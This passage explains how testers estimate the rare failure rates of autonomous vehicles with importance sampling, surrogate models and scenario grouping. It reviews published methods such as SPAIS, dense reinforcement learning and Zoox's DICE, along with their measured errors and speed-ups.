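P_fail = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · F(x)

This is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x) over scenarios drawn from q. The tester can therefore draw N scenarios from q, run them, and calculate

estimate = (1/N) · Σ w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The likelihood ratio w is the weight of each failure. If q makes a kind of failure 100 times as common as in traffic, each one counts as a hundredth of a failure. For continuous parameters, p and q are probability densities and the sum becomes an integral, but the estimate is the same.

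The tester must know q(x), so they can't use the raw output of a genetic algorithm, because the probability that it would generate each scenario is hard to calculate. A common solution is to search for failures, fit a probability distribution around them, and draw new rollouts from that distribution.

Suppose failures have a probability of 0.00001 in traffic and 0.2 under q, and the likelihood ratio is 0.00005 for every failure.

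| | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Expected failures | 100 | 200 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.00005 |
| Estimate | 100 / 10,000,000 = 0.00001 | 200 × 0.00005 / 1,000 = 0.00001 |
| Relative standard error | 10% | 6% |

The error follows from the variation in the number of failures. If a rollout fails with probability s and all weights are equal, the relative standard error is

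√((1 − s) / (N · s))

For s = 0.2 and N = 1,000, this is 6.3%. Plain sampling would need 25 million rollouts, 25,000 times as many, to be as precise.

Equal weights are the ideal case. They occur when the test procedure picks failures in proportion to their frequency in traffic. Suppose instead that 199 of the 200 failures have a weight of 0.00001 and one has a weight of 0.008. The estimate is still close to 0.00001, but that one rollout supplies 80% of it. A second batch of 1,000 rollouts might contain no such failure and give 0.000002, or contain two and give 0.000018. A standard measure of the effective number of failures is

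(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which comes to about 1.6 here. Testers should report it with the estimate, because a count of 200 failures would suggest far more precision than they have.

Long scenarios make uneven weights likely. If the test procedure chooses a disturbance at every time step, the rollout's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.05 at every step gives a weight of 131, while a ratio of 0.95 gives 0.006.

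### When the search misses a kind of failure

Suppose 70% of the failures in traffic involve a car cutting in and 30% involve a pedestrian, and q never produces the pedestrian failures. The formula then adds up only the cut-in failures, so the estimate approaches 0.000007 instead of 0.00001. With 200 cut-in failures of equal weight, the calculated standard error would still be about 6% of the estimate, so the true value would lie outside any normal confidence interval. More rollouts would narrow the interval around 0.000007 without correcting the error.

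To avoid this bias, q(x) must be above zero for every failure that can occur in traffic, but that isn't enough in practice. If q produces a pedestrian failure once in 100,000 rollouts, each such failure has a weight of 0.3. About 99 out of 100 batches of 1,000 rollouts contain none and give an estimate of roughly 0.000007. The remaining batch gives about 0.0003, or 30 times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every tester who runs a single batch will get a figure that is too low.

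Drawing a tenth of the scenarios from p itself caps every weight at 10, which prevents such extreme overestimates. But a hundred ordinary rollouts will almost never contain a failure with a probability of three in a million, so the underlying problem remains. A software update can cause the same problem, because a distribution fitted to the old version's failures may barely cover the new version's.

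*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports this bias in an experiment where a controller keeps a pendulum upright and random pushes can make it fall to the left or right. A cross-entropy search learned to push in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by about half.

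Their own method, SPAIS, chooses each disturbance according to the current state of the simulation, so it can push a pendulum that leans left further left and one that leans right further right. Two small neural networks output the mean and spread of the disturbance. Training makes q resemble the distribution of failures by minimising

Σ p_fail(x) · log(p_fail(x) / q(x))

where p_fail(x) is the probability of x among failures in traffic. This quantity grows without limit if q approaches zero for any scenario that fails, so it discourages the networks from neglecting a kind of failure. To have something to learn from before failures become common, SPAIS also gives partial credit to near misses.

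The researchers tested the methods on the pendulum and on a pedestrian crossing like the one used with adaptive stress testing. The crossing simulation has five disturbances at each of 100 time steps, and its failure probability is 0.000059. They ran ten trials of each method, with 50,000 rollouts per trial. The table shows the average error relative to the true value and the spread between trials.

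| Method | Pendulum | Pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −39% ± 99% | +15% ± 36% |
| Cross-entropy method | −54% ± 5% | −22% ± 11% |
| Earlier reinforcement learning method | −41% ± 28% | −26% ± 55% |
| SPAIS | −4% ± 6% | −2% ± 13% |

The cross-entropy method gives similar wrong results for the pendulum from trial to trial, so repeating it wouldn't expose the error. SPAIS did best on both problems and on two aircraft systems. However, it can't learn from a kind of failure it has never come near, and the car in the crossing uses the simple Intelligent Driver Model. Delecki and colleagues could check the estimates only because simulating that car takes little computation. They ran ten million plain rollouts to establish the true value, which a tester with full driving software could rarely do.

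### Results on driving systems

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) is an early application of failure-rate estimation to a complete driving system, including deep-learning perception and control. It estimates the probability of a highway accident under a model of standard traffic, using importance sampling that adapts as results come in. This method was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling.

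That gain is modest compared with the factor of 25,000 in the idealised example, where failures were rare and all weights were equal. If a failure has a probability of 0.00001, estimating that probability with an error of 10% still takes 500,000 rollouts after a 20-fold reduction. At 30 seconds each, these take 174 days on one machine. O'Kelly and colleagues also report a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world driving, but much of that comes from running simulations in parallel.

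Feng, Sun and colleagues reported far larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at chosen moments, while keeping the estimated failure rate unbiased. Most moments of a drive involve no danger, so they removed those moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The network could then learn from dangerous decisions that would otherwise be scattered among thousands of routine ones.

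The same idea helps with the product of ratios. If the surrounding cars drive normally except at three moments, the ratio is 1 at every other step, so only three factors affect the weight. The researchers tested a real automated vehicle on physical tracks, with simulated traffic added by augmented reality, and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. These figures can't be compared directly with O'Kelly and colleagues' results, because the potential gain over plain sampling increases as failures become rarer, and the two studies tested different vehicles in different traffic.

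### Estimating the rate from a surrogate

When the scenario has very few parameters, a surrogate model can replace most of the rollouts. Bayesian safety validation, the method used in the runway experiment, fits a Gaussian process to completed simulations and uses it to predict which scenarios fail. The runway scenarios had two parameters, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. After 999 simulations, the surrogate classified a grid of 250,000 points. The estimated failure rate was the share of p(x) in the region it classified as failing.

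The method alternates between choosing simulations where the surrogate is uncertain, on the predicted boundary of a failure region, and inside a predicted failure region. Moss and colleagues compared the three strategies on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer, using 90 samples each time.

| How the search chose samples | Share that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
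|---|---|---|
| Uncertain areas only | 4% | 4% |
| Failure boundary only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

The strategy that found the most failures estimated the probability of failure poorly. The boundary strategy missed nearly all of that probability because it kept refining the edge of a region it had already found. Exploring uncertain areas found few failures but estimated their probability well, so a team that wants both failures to fix and a failure rate should reserve part of its budget for exploration.

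Moss and colleagues say that their work supplements the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. But a grid of this kind becomes too large with many driving parameters. With 500 values for each of six parameters, it would have about 16 million billion points, so the tester would have to sample the surrogate's predictions instead.

### Zoox's grouping of recorded scenarios

Importance sampling also works on recorded traffic, and a company doesn't need a formula for p(x) if its recordings represent its normal driving. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues at Zoox, 2024) describes a way to choose which recordings to simulate first.

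The researchers trained a neural network on 14 million ten-second recordings by hiding parts of each scene and making the network reconstruct them. The network learned to describe each scenario with 64 numbers, which are similar for similar situations. They then trained an added component on 80,000 simulated results, half of them collisions, to predict the probability of a collision, which serves as a difficulty score.

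Their sampling method, DICE, groups scenarios by these numbers and the difficulty score. It draws from difficult groups more often but keeps some probability for every group. If each group's weight is 1 plus its average difficulty, for example, the hardest group is at most twice as likely to be drawn as the easiest. To estimate the total number of collisions, the tester scales up the count in each group by the inverse of the share simulated. Here is an invented example with two groups:

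| Group | Scenarios | Simulated | Collisions found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn across traffic | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Empty straight road | 90,000 | 900 | 1 | 100 |

The estimated collision rate is 0.3%, or 300 collisions in 100,000 scenarios, while the raw rate among the simulated scenarios is 1.1%. A third of the estimate depends on a single collision on a straight road, so simulating more scenarios from the easy group would make the estimate more reliable.

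To evaluate the method, Farid and colleagues simulated all 800,000 scenarios, about 50,000 miles of driving, and found 1,300 collisions. Selecting only the scenarios with the highest difficulty scores found collisions fastest, but it missed 8% of the groups, while DICE covered them all. Selecting only the hardest scenarios also gives no clear way to estimate the overall failure rate without past data.

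The 1,300 collisions amount to one every 38 miles, an implausibly high rate for a robotaxi on the road. The researchers acknowledge that the training data for their difficulty score included false collisions, some because the simulated vehicle departed from its recorded path. DICE can reproduce the full simulation's collision count with fewer rollouts, but it can't correct errors in the simulator. The difficulty score also depends on how earlier software versions failed, so the researchers suggest updating it with recent results.

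The savings can matter for everyday development. Farid and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a developer wants to show that a violation occurs at most once in 50,000 miles, and simulates ten times that distance at 35 mph. At the cloud price they quote, this costs about 23,000 dollars per service area for every code change. (Their total of 93,000 dollars implies four areas.)

With any of these methods, an error in p(x) causes an error in the estimated failure rate. If pedestrians walk briskly across wet streets twice as often as the traffic model assumes, the true contribution of those failures is twice the estimate, even if the standard error is small. Testers can keep the completed rollouts and recalculate the weights when they get better traffic data. They need new rollouts only if scenarios that the old test distribution hardly covered are common under the revised model.
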